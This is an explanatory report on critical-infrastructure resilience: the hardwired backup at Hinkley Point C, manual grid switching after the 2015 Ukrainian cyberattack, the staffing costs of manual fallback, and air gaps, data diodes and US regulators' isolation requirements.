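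The inspection covered a trial run of tests on version 2.0, intended to find problems before the final version, 2.1, underwent full factory acceptance tests. The inspector rated the staff's competence, the safety documents and the management of the tests green, meaning no formal action was necessary. Two points needed attention before the final tests: a fault in the tool that generated checksums for tracing test scenarios and reports, and the lack of a formal process for checking the scenarios.

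These results show that the testing was well organised, but not that the system fails only once in 1,000 demands, which remains a design claim. The system has also not yet protected an operating reactor at Hinkley Point C, where the first unit should begin generating in 2030, according to IET's *Hinkley Point C faces further delays as costs continue to mount*.

### The cost and the gross disproportion test

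In January 2024 NNB GenCo, the EDF company building Hinkley Point C, announced further delays and cost increases. It said British regulations had led to 7,000 design changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. ONR could not trace all 7,000 changes. About 2,000 came from the detailed design stage, and NNB GenCo classed only 7% of those as having a significant impact on safety, cost or schedule. But when ONR asked which groups of regulatory changes mattered most, the company's list included how much reliability it could claim for software.

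ONR accepts that the change to the control systems was substantial. It required design, development, testing and approval, as well as more building space and cooling, and took more effort than EDF and AREVA had estimated. ONR's review does not state a cost for the backup, so the backup's share of the project's overruns is unclear.

Most of the burden seems to have been engineering work. NNB GenCo added a floor to two of the four buildings that house safety equipment, as part of a wider redesign of the ventilation. According to ONR, the control and ventilation changes together added less than 2% to the concrete in the main civil works, but redesigning the buildings and rearranging the equipment inside them was a larger task. NNB GenCo also needed diverse controls for some ventilation equipment because it had moved that equipment into the highest safety class, and it chose a second non-computerised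 system to provide them.

British law gave the company a way to object. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report by a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, explains the test. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, operators must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. They must adopt a safety measure unless its cost in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A cost somewhat greater than the benefit does not justify leaving the measure out.

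EDF and AREVA never argued that the backup or any other design change was disproportionate, even as the costs became clearer, and neither did NNB GenCo. ONR treats this as support for its view that the changes were proportionate, but the support is weak because ONR was reviewing its own conduct and a company may stay silent for other reasons. Fingleton found that operators do not typically appeal against ONR's decisions, and that companies have little financial incentive to challenge excessive demands because much of the industry is a near-monopoly. The designers did accept the cost, though perhaps only because a dispute would have been worse.

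### A later argument about cyberattack

In 2024 ONR also argued that hardwired backup equipment resists cyberattack and can stop a fault from escalating if attackers compromise the computers. It said this benefit alone made "a compelling case" for the backup, given the current level of threat. It added that without the backup, the operator would have to put much more effort into protecting its software, so the backup might save money over the plant's life.

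ONR gives no estimate of those savings. The benefit also cannot explain the original decision, because ONR says it emerged in the decade after the assessment. The 2009 objections to the two platforms were about unproven reliability, connections between systems and missing manual controls. The benefit can still be a good reason to keep the hardwired backup, because an attacker who gains access to a network can alter a program but cannot rewire a circuit that only sends information out. The shared sensors need separate protection, because false readings could also make the backup respond incorrectly.

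### The critics' case

Kathryn Porter, an energy consultant, criticizes the requirement on her blog, Watt-Logic. She ranks the "redundant analogue control system" among the most costly of ONR's demands and writes that it forced a complete redesign of the control room and extensive rerouting of cables. She argues that the plant's design already addressed most of the risk, because its control systems had no outside connection, their power supplies were redundant and diverse, and platforms such as Teleperm XS were well validated.

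Porter argues more broadly that safety spending has diminishing returns. The last small reduction in a risk often costs far more than earlier ones, and a regulator that keeps demanding such reductions can make nuclear power too expensive to build. The country then faces other risks, such as blackouts and unaffordable energy, which a nuclear safety regulator does not have to weigh. Porter also cites a US Department of Energy handbook that attributes about 80% of events in high-risk industries to human error, and concludes that regulators focus too much on equipment.

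Bickel's finding that American reactors gain little from making shutdown logic more reliable gives this argument some support. But the finding depends on a separate manual route to shutdown, and HSE's inspectors doubted that the original EPR had an adequate one. EDF and AREVA also found in a sensitivity study that this plant's estimated risk depended on the high reliability figures for its software. Adding hardwired manual controls without a full set of automatic functions might have been a cheaper compromise, but operators would then have had to respond in the first half hour of an accident.

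Some of Porter's factual claims are doubtful. She presents the backup as protection against cyberattack and rare events, and suspects that ONR's real concern was electromagnetic pulses from a military attack. Neither cyberattack nor pulses are given as the reason for a hardware backup in the 2009 objections, and an air gap would not have resolved those objections. She also writes that the French and Finnish regulators had already approved the design, but both had asked for changes, and the Finnish version had its own hardwired backup. Some of the control-room work probably came from the separate demand for better displays and manual controls.

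Fingleton makes a more general criticism. His taskforce called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and concluded that regulators often make costly decisions out of proportion to the risk. It also blamed companies for failing to challenge those decisions or control their costs. On this view, the backup may be good engineering, but nobody involved may have had a strong reason to ask whether a cheaper solution would do.

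### What the 2027 reforms could change

The review's summary of its core recommendations does not mention hardwired backups or control systems. It proposes that the government, instead of individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable, so that regulators and companies share a benchmark for judging what is reasonably practicable. It also proposes a commission to make final decisions on major nuclear regulatory questions.

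The government has accepted the recommendations. It expects to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to legislative timelines, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* (2026). The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, has asked industry and regulators to remove "duplicative or gold-plated processes". As World Nuclear News describes it, the plan does not specifically change the requirement for a backup.

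A new standard of tolerable risk could still affect future reactors. The EPR needed a third system because the estimated risk was too high with only two software platforms, given the failure rates the regulator could accept for them. If the government tolerates more risk, a designer with similar platforms might not need a third system. The reform would not make it easier to show that software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a designer who still needed a combined failure rate of one in a billion would face the same problem as EDF and AREVA.

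The taskforce's remit also excluded nuclear security, so a decision based only on its safety reasoning could overlook protection against cyberattack, which ONR now considers sufficient reason to have the backup. Such savings are less likely at Hinkley Point C, because its designers have already done most of the work. Porter writes that Sizewell C, the next British EPR, will be an exact replica of Hinkley Point C. If so, it will have the same backup without the expense of developing it again.

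## Electricity grids: keeping the ability to switch by hand

Hinkley Point C's hardwired backup will start automatically, because a reactor accident leaves operators little time to act. An electric utility can often rely on people instead. If its remote controls fail, crews can drive to the substations and operate the switches by hand. This takes hours and prolongs the blackout, but power can usually still be restored. Ukrainian crews did this after a cyberattack in December 2015. American engineers and legislators then debated whether their own, more automated grid should keep the same ability.

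### How operators switch a substation

At a substation, transformers change the voltage, and circuit breakers connect or disconnect each line. A breaker is a switch that can interrupt a heavy current. The dispatcher who controls it normally sits in a control room many miles away, with a diagram of the network on a screen. To open a breaker, the dispatcher selects it and confirms the command, which travels over a communications link to a small computer at the substation. That computer energises a coil, which releases a charged spring that drives the breaker's contacts apart. A sensor then reports the new position to the control room. Engineers call this system SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition.

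Protective relays work separately from the dispatcher. They measure current and voltage locally and trip the breaker within a fraction of a second when a line short-circuits. No crew could react that fast, so crews operating a grid by hand replace only the dispatcher's remote switching and leave the automatic protection in place.

To switch by hand, a crew takes its orders by telephone or radio and repeats each one back. At the substation, the crew turns a selector from "remote" to "local", which blocks commands from the control room, and works the breaker from a panel or from buttons on its cabinet. If the battery that powers the breaker's release coil is flat, the crew can usually release the operating spring with a lever and rewind it with a hand crank. The crew opens the breaker before the disconnect switches on either side of it, because those switches can't safely interrupt a load and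 opening one too early may draw a dangerous arc.

The crew also has to report the meter readings, because the dispatcher's screen may be blank or wrong. Dispatchers then restore power to customers in stages, since heaters and refrigerators all start together after an outage and the surge can trip the line again.

In some newer substations, the local panel is a touchscreen that sends commands through the same digital relays as the control room, so a worker using it at the equipment still depends on software. A utility that wants a fully manual fallback also needs a direct circuit or a mechanical handle.

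### The Ukrainian outage

On 23 December 2015, intruders remotely opened breakers at three regional distribution companies in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power. The official American account is *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Investigators interviewed staff at the companies but could not independently review the technical evidence. In 2021 CISA added that the US government attributes the attack to Russian state actors.

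The three companies switched to manual operation and restored service after several hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016), a report for the North American electricity industry. One company, Kyivoblenergo, reported losing 30 substations for three hours. Lee and colleagues suspected that the public count of 27 substations for all three companies was too low.

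In some places, crews could not restore power remotely because the attackers had wrecked some of the digital controls they needed. Crews still had power back within six hours, Behr and Sobczak reported in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* (E&E News, July 2016). Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited people who "got in trucks and knew where to go".

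The outage hit local distribution networks and left the crews a fairly small task, with a few dozen substations to visit. Lee and colleagues rated the effect on the national power system as low, since the outage reached a very small share of Ukraine's consumers and lasted only hours. Restoring normal control took much longer, and all three companies were still operating under constraints when the American alert appeared two months later.

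### Why Ukraine still had manual switches

E&E News described the switches as "Soviet-era manual controls". Marcus Sachs was then chief security officer of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid. He said in *Power Play*, a 2017 article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, that Ukraine's older equipment and the way it ran its grid still followed the Soviet model. In *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids*, a 2019 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Fairley likewise attributed the quick recovery to a "relatively shallow level of digital automation".

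This evidence suggests that Ukraine kept its ability to switch by hand through inertia. The three companies had added remote control at a number of substations, which Lee and colleagues thought made the companies attractive targets, but the older manual switches stayed in place. There is no sign that anyone kept those switches as a safeguard or paid extra to do so.

American politicians sometimes described Ukraine's manual switching as more than a fallback. Senator Angus King's office wrote in a 2019 press release, *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks*, that Ukraine "relies on manual technology to operate its grid". But hackers could cut the power there only because the electricity companies no longer relied on manual operation.

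Sachs instead thought that Ukraine's standardised grid was easier to attack, and that North America was safer because its many private utilities had built their systems differently. An attacker who broke into one would have to start again at the next. The attack weakens this argument, because Lee and colleagues found that the three companies all lost control of their distribution management systems even though each used a different one. The companies recovered by using switches that needed no software.

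### The American argument over manual control

The case for older controls predates the Ukrainian attack. In 2005 Michael Assante, a former naval intelligence officer and chief security officer of a large utility, moved to Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. There he led the Aurora test, which showed that remote signals alone could wreck a large generator. In 2015, two months before the attack, he published *The Case for Simplicity in Energy Infrastructure* with Tim Roxey of NERC and Andy Bochman of the Idaho laboratory.

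The three argued that hundreds of digital devices now surrounded every major piece of grid equipment, with parts from countless suppliers and software that nobody could fully understand. They said attackers would get in eventually, so the most important equipment needed protection that did not depend on keeping them out. One of them recalled a man called Fred who, a generation earlier, slept at the substation with his dog and changed settings when told to. For the most vital parts of the grid, they proposed hiring people like Fred again or installing simple controls with no outside connection.

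Some industry leaders agreed, at least in public. Tom Fanning, head of the utility Southern Company, said the industry could run manually because "we used to do it". Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, asked whether operators could prepare to run the grid by hand in a degraded state to keep the power on. He still wanted to keep automation because it showed operators what was happening on their networks.

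The objections E&E News collected were partly about priorities. Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, called pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence "a step backward", and wanted utilities to write better software and patch it faster. Eric Spiegel, head of Siemens USA, which sells grid equipment, said that much of the American grid was old and that a smarter one would help prevent blackouts. He conceded that a smarter grid would also give attackers more points of entry.

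Marty Edwards, who ran the US government's response team for industrial cyberattacks, said that a utility with staff in one small region can keep some manual control fairly easily, but one spread over several states will struggle. Each utility would have to decide where manual control mattered enough to keep.

Thomas's objection is weaker than it sounds, because a utility can both patch its software and keep a hand crank, even though the two compete for money and staff. Edwards's point is harder to answer, since it applies even to a utility that is convinced of the need for manual switching.

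### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

King and Senator Jim Risch of Idaho took up the idea in the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act. The version before Congress in 2016 would have provided $11.5 million for national laboratories to test how well "analog and nondigital" controls withstand remote attack. Congress passed the Act as part of the defence authorisation for 2020.

According to King's office, the Act had three main provisions. The national laboratories would run a two-year pilot to identify new kinds of vulnerability and test technology, such as analog devices, that could isolate the most critical systems. A working group of government agencies, laboratories and industry would evaluate the results and develop a national strategy. The Secretary of Energy would then report to Congress on whether the techniques were feasible. The Act covered only the parts of the energy sector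 where an attack could have catastrophic regional or national effects.

Fairley listed four approaches engineers were considering at the time. Three came under the Act: strengthening manual backups, keeping some equipment under manual control permanently, and declining some digital controls from the start. The last two are deliberate non-adoption in the strict sense, because the utility would go without remote control of that equipment even in normal operation.

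Roxey was developing the fourth, a box about the size of two stacked decks of cards. It sits between the control system and the switch for a large rotating machine, such as a city's water pump. A simple circuit inside monitors the grid's alternating current and blocks any command that would connect the pump out of step with it. The box has no network connection, and nobody can reprogram it. Like the British hardwired backup, it leaves the digital system in control but limits the damage it can do. Bochman said in 2019 that such projects had received limited support because they went against the trend towards more complicated controls.

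In June 2022 the Department of Energy published the *National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy*, which Congress had asked for. The department urged engineers to plan for cyberattack from the start of a design and to limit the possible damage by physical means as well as by network security. It set out a programme of training, research and design advice, but did not call for a general return to manual control.

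It is unclear whether any utility removed digital control because of the Act. The provisions that King's office listed did not require this, and a utility that wanted to take a breaker off its network would have had to decide to do so and pay for it itself. By contrast, NERC's cybersecurity standards were already mandatory for the high-voltage system, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to ASIS.

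### Engineering out the worst consequences

Idaho National Laboratory developed the thinking behind the Act into a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It has four steps:

1. The company's managers and engineers list the few events that it could not tolerate, such as the loss of equipment that would take a year to replace. They assume that a skilled attacker is already inside the network.
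2. They trace everything each event depends on, including equipment, software, suppliers, staff and documents.
3. They work out how an attacker could use those dependencies to cause the event.
4. They change the equipment or the procedure so that the attack can no longer have that result, or so that staff can detect it and recover in time.

If an attacker destroyed a city's water pumps, for example, the city might be short of drinking water for weeks or months while it waited for new ones. Better passwords would make the attack less likely. With a device like Roxey's, a command to connect a pump out of step would fail even if the attacker controlled the whole network. The utility could also remove remote control of the switch that connects the pump and send a worker to operate it, or buy a spare pump.

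The method doesn't require a company to estimate how likely a skilled attack is, which nobody can do well. The US nuclear regulator's staff dealt with shared software failure in much the same way in 2022. The method also keeps costs down, since a company reserves the most expensive changes for a few functions. Its weak point is that it gives no protection against a disaster left off the list in the first step.

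This form of refusal is more practical for an operator than returning to the grid of the 1970s. The operator keeps software out of a particular function for a stated reason, which it can record when it makes the decision.

### How much manual capability remains

The only recent figures come from an annual survey of industry in general by SANS (2026), a company that sells cybersecurity training. The survey covers operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. This year SANS asked respondents whether their critical operations could continue safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially and 40% did not know. Most of the remaining 11% presumably said no.

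The survey had 696 respondents, so the 15% is roughly 100 people. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on that figure would be less than three percentage points. The greater uncertainty is about who answered. Zorz describes them as the people who would run the manual controls, but Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, calls them IT and security professionals. If Muncaster is right, some of the 40% may never have had reason to ask the engineers. The respondents also work in many industries, and a chemical plant can be much harder to run by hand than a substation.

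Hinton (2026) notes in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven security vendors sponsored the survey, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. Those companies benefit from alarming figures, though more from figures on undetected intrusions than on manual operation. All the answers are also self-assessments, and a company that calls itself fully capable may never have tried operating by hand.

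Senior executives were far more confident in a separate SANS survey of security leaders. Everyone who answered expected production to continue if attackers took over the company's office network. Of these, 38% expected it to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected it to continue for a time on manual controls. SANS did not say how many leaders took part, and it asked them a different question, so the two surveys' results are not directly comparable. Only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical testing, which makes their unanimous confidence hard to trust.

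Forty-eight hours is short by the standards of recent attacks. Among the ransomware incidents in the survey, 31% stopped a facility or system for eight to thirty days, and another 11% for one to three months. In Ukraine, power returned within hours, but the companies worked under constraints for at least two months. A crew that can reconnect customers once may not be able to keep switching by hand for weeks.

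In January 2016, American regulators reported that all nine utilities they reviewed had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout. The report still listed 102 pages of possible improvements, including more battery capacity for restarting the system, according to E&E News. The nine utilities had agreed to take part, so they may have been better prepared than most.

The need for such plans may be growing. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, warned in its November 2026 report *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that attackers now use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. The coalition wants operational resilience to become a central aim of American policy on AI security.

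### The cost of people

The main expense of keeping manual switches is the staff who know how to use them. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people. Holidays, illness and training bring that to about five. A utility with 400 substations would therefore need about 2,000 people to keep one operator on duty at each.

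Employing 2,000 people at $100,000 a year each would cost $200 million a year, more than the one-time cost of Limerick's digital conversion. North America has more than 55,000 transmission substations, according to ASIS, and staffing them all would take about 275,000 people, who would have almost nothing to do in most weeks.

Mobile crews are the obvious alternative, and Ukraine relied on them. Suppose that a utility wants two-person crews to reach all 400 substations within six hours. If driving and switching take an hour per site, each crew can cover six sites, so the utility needs 67 crews on duty. If the sites are far apart and each takes three hours, a crew can cover only two, and the utility needs 200. The table assumes that every position is staffed round the clock:

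| Arrangement | Employees needed |
|---|---|
| One person at each of 400 substations | 2,000 |
| Mobile crews, one hour per site | 670 |
| Mobile crews, three hours per site | 2,000 |
| One person at each of 20 priority substations | 100 |

In the spread-out territory, using mobile crews takes no fewer people than permanent staffing, which illustrates Edwards's objection. A real utility could manage with fewer employees by calling in off-duty staff, borrowing crews from its neighbours or accepting a longer blackout. But the crews in this example visit each site only once. If the remote controls stay down for days, somebody has to go back whenever demand shifts or a line fails.

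This is why plans for manual fallback usually concentrate on priority sites, such as the substations that supply hospitals and waterworks or help to restart power stations. Assante and his co-authors wanted Freds only for the most vital equipment, and the Act applied only where failure could be catastrophic. A large utility could justify the expense of a hundred people for 20 sites to its regulator, but not the expense of two thousand people, at least until an attack has shown that it needs them.

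Utilities find it harder to budget for skill than for headcount. Crews still switch equipment by hand when they isolate it for maintenance, which keeps up the basic technique. They get much less practice at running a whole network without SCADA, with dispatchers tracking the state of every breaker by telephone. Fanning's remark that the industry "used to do it" describes an older workforce, much of which has retired.

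In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. A third were deploying AI or automation to make up for staff shortages, most often to detect threats, but threat detection doesn't replace someone who can operate a breaker.

Regular exercises could preserve some of this knowledge, but the people who would do the work are often absent from them. Security leaders told SANS that IT security staff must attend 83% of their exercises, while plant managers and frontline operators must attend 58%. Every year, 29% of organisations test their recovery plans. Of those that do and also include control systems in their continuity planning, 46% expect to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Testing may not explain the whole difference, since well-prepared companies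 are also more likely to test.

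## Air gaps: keeping control networks disconnected

Crews who can operate a substation's switches by hand limit the damage after attackers have reached its controls. An air gap should stop attackers from reaching the controls at all. It costs very little to include in a new plant, but anyone with a good reason to connect the network can later end the isolation by plugging in a cable.

### What an air gap prevents

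Without a network path to a controller, an intruder on the internet can't log in to it or exploit a flaw in its software. Malware that spreads by itself between office computers can't reach it either.

But engineers still have to bring in software updates and new settings, and they plug in laptops to diagnose faults. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for reactor owners, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), treats carrying files by hand as an indirect connection, a "sneaker net". It warns that malicious code on inserted media can still reach a standalone system, and that staff may unknowingly add a device with built-in communications. The guide therefore advises owners to protect standalone systems as diligently as networked ones.

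Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of malware crossing an air gap. It damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant whose control network had no internet connection. It spread through portable media, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's page *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*. Its makers had programmed it to recognise its target and act without outside instructions once it had crossed the gap.

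American nuclear plants now restrict thumb drives, discs and laptops. Staff need authorisation to use a device for a specific task, and they must scan it for viruses and avoid moving it from less secure to more secure equipment. NEI concludes that the plants are "well protected from attacks like Stuxnet". That is optimistic about scanning, because scanners mostly detect known malware, and Stuxnet had circulated for about a year before anyone identified it. Reducing the number of devices that cross the gap protects the plants more dependably.

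### How a one-way link works

A complete air gap also stops useful information from leaving the control network. Maintenance engineers want to see from their offices how a pump is wearing, and managers want to know how much the plant is producing. A data diode lets these readings out without letting commands in.

A data diode has only a transmitter on its protected side and only a receiver on its outer side. The transmitter is usually a light source and the receiver a light sensor, joined by an optical fibre. An intruder who controls every computer on the outer side still has nothing that can send light back. A firewall can also block incoming traffic, but it does so with software rules, which an administrator can get wrong or an attacker can change. In a 2022 draft revision of its guide, the NRC preferred a one-way link that doesn't depend on software.

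Diodes are awkward to use because most network equipment relies on replies. A computer sends some data, waits for an acknowledgement and sends the data again if none arrives. A diode blocks the acknowledgement, so engineers place a computer on each side. The inner computer collects the readings, gives the plant equipment the replies it needs and sends the data across. The outer computer reassembles the data for its users. The inner computer gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it may send everything more than once. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations by dropping these exchanges.

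Diodes have spread beyond nuclear power. NERC, the grid's standards body, recognised in December 2011 that they provide strong security. Its auditors were finding them at more and more sites, according to T&D World's *NERC Recognizes Security of Unidirectional Communications* (2012).

A diode doesn't solve the problem that Stuxnet exposed. The NRC's 2022 draft says a diode alone is inadequate because attackers can get around it through suppliers, portable media, wireless links or physical access. Staff have to carry updates in because they can't come through the diode. The draft advises owners to check each update for known malware and make sure nobody alters it on the way.

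### How isolation became a duty at American reactors

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered reactor owners to deal with certain weaknesses in their computer systems, including access by modem. It issued that order in February 2002 and another in April 2003, according to the NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). A general rule, 10 CFR 73.54, followed in 2009.

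eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* requires owners to provide "high assurance" that they have adequately protected digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness. The rule does not mention air gaps or diodes. Isolation becomes binding through the cybersecurity plan that each owner must submit to the NRC for approval.

The 2010 guide describes an arrangement the NRC would accept, with five levels of protection. Safety and security equipment belongs in the innermost, Level 4. Data may flow only outward, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, and no device at a lower level may start an exchange with a higher one. For individual devices, the guide states that complete digital isolation is "preferred whenever feasible".

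Owners could propose other methods. But once the NRC has approved a plan, the owner needs the agency's permission for any change that would make the plan less effective. A manager who wants a new connection into Level 4 therefore can't justify it by convenience alone. In most other industries, the company can make that decision itself.

Only one of the 55 operating nuclear plants based its cybersecurity plan on the NRC's guide, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). The other 54 used an industry template that the NRC had accepted. The guide and the template both list 147 security controls, from technical barriers to management procedures. The audit describes the plants' critical systems as isolated from outside networks, including the internet. There may not be an air gap at every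 boundary, since the NRC's current inspection procedure, *Cybersecurity* (2026), lists firewalls alongside air gaps and one-way devices.

The decision to isolate these systems was mainly the regulator's, though owners pay for the protection. In 2010 the NRC extended the rule to equipment outside the reactor systems that could affect radiological safety. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the owners' lobby group, petitioned the NRC to narrow the rule to digital equipment that could directly cause core damage or the sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC denied the petition seven years later (NRC, 2021).

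### Looser rules and fewer inspections

The NRC has since begun to relax its position. The 2010 guide prohibited devices at lower levels from initiating contact with those at higher levels. The 2022 draft would allow exceptions if the owner fully justified each one and analysed the risk. The draft also described digital isolation as one way to meet many of the requirements, without calling it the preferred way. The NRC issued the final revision in February 2023.

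In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules. The agency responded with *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a set of proposals published in June. One would remove about 19% of the controls in the NRC's guide, or roughly 28 controls if the original total is 147. Applicants for new reactors could also choose an alternative rule that bases protection on the consequences of an attack. The NRC expects the proposals to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, but they also cover drug testing, physical security and fuel storage, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of isolation.

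Another proposal would end a requirement for isolated computers that covers documents, not plant controls. Owners currently have to keep safeguards information, which includes sensitive details of a plant's security, on standalone computers. The NRC would let staff view it from networked ones. It argues that standalone computers are a significant burden, especially for companies designing new reactors, and that cybersecurity has matured since it wrote the requirement. An engineer could give the same two reasons for connecting a control system.

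These proposals would not cancel the one-way boundaries in existing plants' approved plans, but the NRC will check those boundaries less often. From 2022 to 2025 it inspected each plant's cybersecurity every two years, and in 2026 it moved to every three. That cuts inspections from 27 a year to 19, and each team has shrunk from four people to three. A team normally spends one week on site and examines three critical systems, while a typical plant has hundreds of systems of all kinds.

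Inspectors have found hundreds of deficiencies since 2022, although the NRC Office of the Inspector General judged the inspection programme "fundamentally robust". A deficiency can concern any of the 147 controls, so the total does not measure how often isolation failed. No owner has ever reported an attack under the NRC's special rule for cybersecurity events, but this is not reassuring, because the NRC says owners have used its general safety and security reporting channels instead.

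### How connections accumulate elsewhere

Most operators in other industries don't need a regulator's approval for each new link, and each one has a sensible purpose. The examples below draw on the Australian centre's advice and on a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026).

| Connection | Why a company adds it | What it may lose by disconnecting |
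|---|---|---|
| Remote access for a supplier | A specialist can fix a fault without travelling | Expert help during a breakdown |
| Link to the business network | Managers see output as it happens | Automatic reports and orders |
| Licence server | The supplier can check that the customer has paid | The ability to reinstall or restart software |
| Cloud service | The supplier maintains the monitoring tools | Monitoring and stored data |
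| Shared login and time servers | One IT team can serve the whole company | Staff logins and accurate clocks |

Shared services are especially easy to overlook. A company may have separate control and office networks on paper but run both on the same physical computers, or store the control system's backups in the office data centre. If it disconnects the office network, the control system may stop working.

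Some connections are unintentional. According to NRC guidance, a digital replacement for an analog instrument often includes features the old one could not have had, such as wireless communication. Replacing a gauge may therefore create a way into the plant's systems that the engineer did not intend.

In 2011, Sean McGurk, who then ran the US Department of Homeland Security's national cybersecurity centre, told Congress that hundreds of assessments at private companies had never found a control network fully separate from the business network. The assessors found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and about 250 in the most extreme cases. These figures are old, and the companies may not have been typical, but the findings suggest that an operator shouldn't assume it has an air gap without checking.

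Internet scans give a more recent but cruder measure. In 2024 the security company Censys counted more than 145,000 industrial control systems exposed to the internet worldwide, over a third of them in North America. A scan can't always show what a device controls, and some of the devices it finds may be decoys or minor building equipment.

In April 2026, six US federal agencies confirmed that Iranian-affiliated hackers were exploiting internet-facing control devices in the water, energy and government sectors, and that some victims had suffered disruption and financial losses, according to Crowell & Moring. Intrusions also hit dozens of systems in Minnesota, and CISA then urged water utilities to secure their exposed controllers, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches 'CI Fortify' to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict* and related coverage.

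Physical barriers can also fail when people leave them open for convenience. In 2017 intruders reached a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers, which shut down equipment when a process becomes dangerous. Each controller had a key switch that blocked reprogramming when set to "run". Staff had left the switches in the programming position, so the intruders could load their own code over the network. An unexpected plant shutdown led investigators to the attack. A key switch works without software, but it only protects the controller if engineers turn it back after every change.

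### From permanent gaps to isolation on demand

A permanent gap suits a system that has little to exchange with the outside world, such as the isolated computer that long carried orders to American nuclear missile crews. Utilities need to exchange much more with suppliers, neighbouring networks and their own offices. In 2026 Western governments began asking utilities to prepare to disconnect in a crisis, while accepting that they would otherwise stay connected.

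CISA launched its CI Fortify initiative on 5 May 2026, modelled on advice the Australian government had published the year before. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the agency said operators should expect that in a conflict, telecommunications, internet services and suppliers will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to their control networks. American officials were particularly worried that China might sabotage infrastructure to deter Western countries from defending Taiwan.

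CISA wants operators to be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months". It advises them to first identify customers they can't cut off, such as military bases and other essential services, and decide how much service those customers need, then work out which control equipment can deliver it without outside help. In case isolation fails, it also advises them to back up important files and practise replacing damaged systems or switching to manual operation.

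On 28 July, the Australian centre, CISA, the FBI and other partners published more detailed guidance that distinguishes physical separation from isolation. A physically separate control network shares no switches, routers or computers with any other network, though links may still join them. Isolation is the ability to cut those links and keep operating. An operator needs separation first, because it can't disconnect equipment that both networks depend on. On-demand isolation therefore requires much of the same investment as a permanent air gap.

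The guidance recommends disconnecting in stages as the threat grows, and illustrates this with a fictitious electricity transmission company:

1. Block remote workers from the control network.
2. Block remote access from computers on the company's own premises.
3. Cut every link between the control network and the company's other networks.
4. Cut the less important links to other organisations' control networks.
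5. Disconnect the control network and vital systems completely.

The company should decide in advance what would trigger each stage, and keep a paper copy of the plan. The triggers are hard to set because disconnecting early disrupts the business, possibly for a false alarm, while waiting gives an intruder more time.

Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, made a related objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. He argued that isolation isn't enough unless operators also have control inside their networks, because attackers often enter through trusted connections or stolen credentials long before a crisis. His company sells products for that purpose, but CISA's own assumptions support him. Disconnecting would stop an intruder who is opening breakers remotely, as happened in Ukraine, but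 not malware that acts on its own, as Stuxnet did. CISA therefore pairs isolation with recovery.

### Obstacles to running alone

The agencies acknowledge that some operators can't physically isolate their networks. An operator with scattered sites may need a telecommunications carrier to connect them, and some essential services have to be accessible from the internet. For scattered sites, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends strong encryption on dedicated devices and advises operators to treat the carrier's network as potentially hostile. Encryption protects the messages, but the sites still lose contact if the carrier's service fails. The centre accepts software-defined divisions within a shared network only as a temporary measure.

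Isolation also makes some security problems worse. Software goes without updates, and outside specialists can no longer monitor the network for threats. Staff rely more on removable media, and the machines that scan those media may be out of date. A plant that has been isolated for weeks may therefore be more exposed to malware like Stuxnet than it was on the first day.

Operators in the same crisis would also compete for repair specialists, fuel and chemicals. Energy and transport companies could serve some customers before others, but Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that the water sector isn't designed to do that.

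Few operators have shown that they could last as long as CISA wants. In the SANS survey, few said they were fully capable of running by hand for even two days. Isolation should be easier than fully manual operation because an isolated plant can keep using its own computers, but the July guidance warns that staff will probably have to take over some automatic processes. It recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together, because testing only some of them can miss a shared dependency. Such a test may put the service at risk, so a cautious operator has a reason to postpone it.

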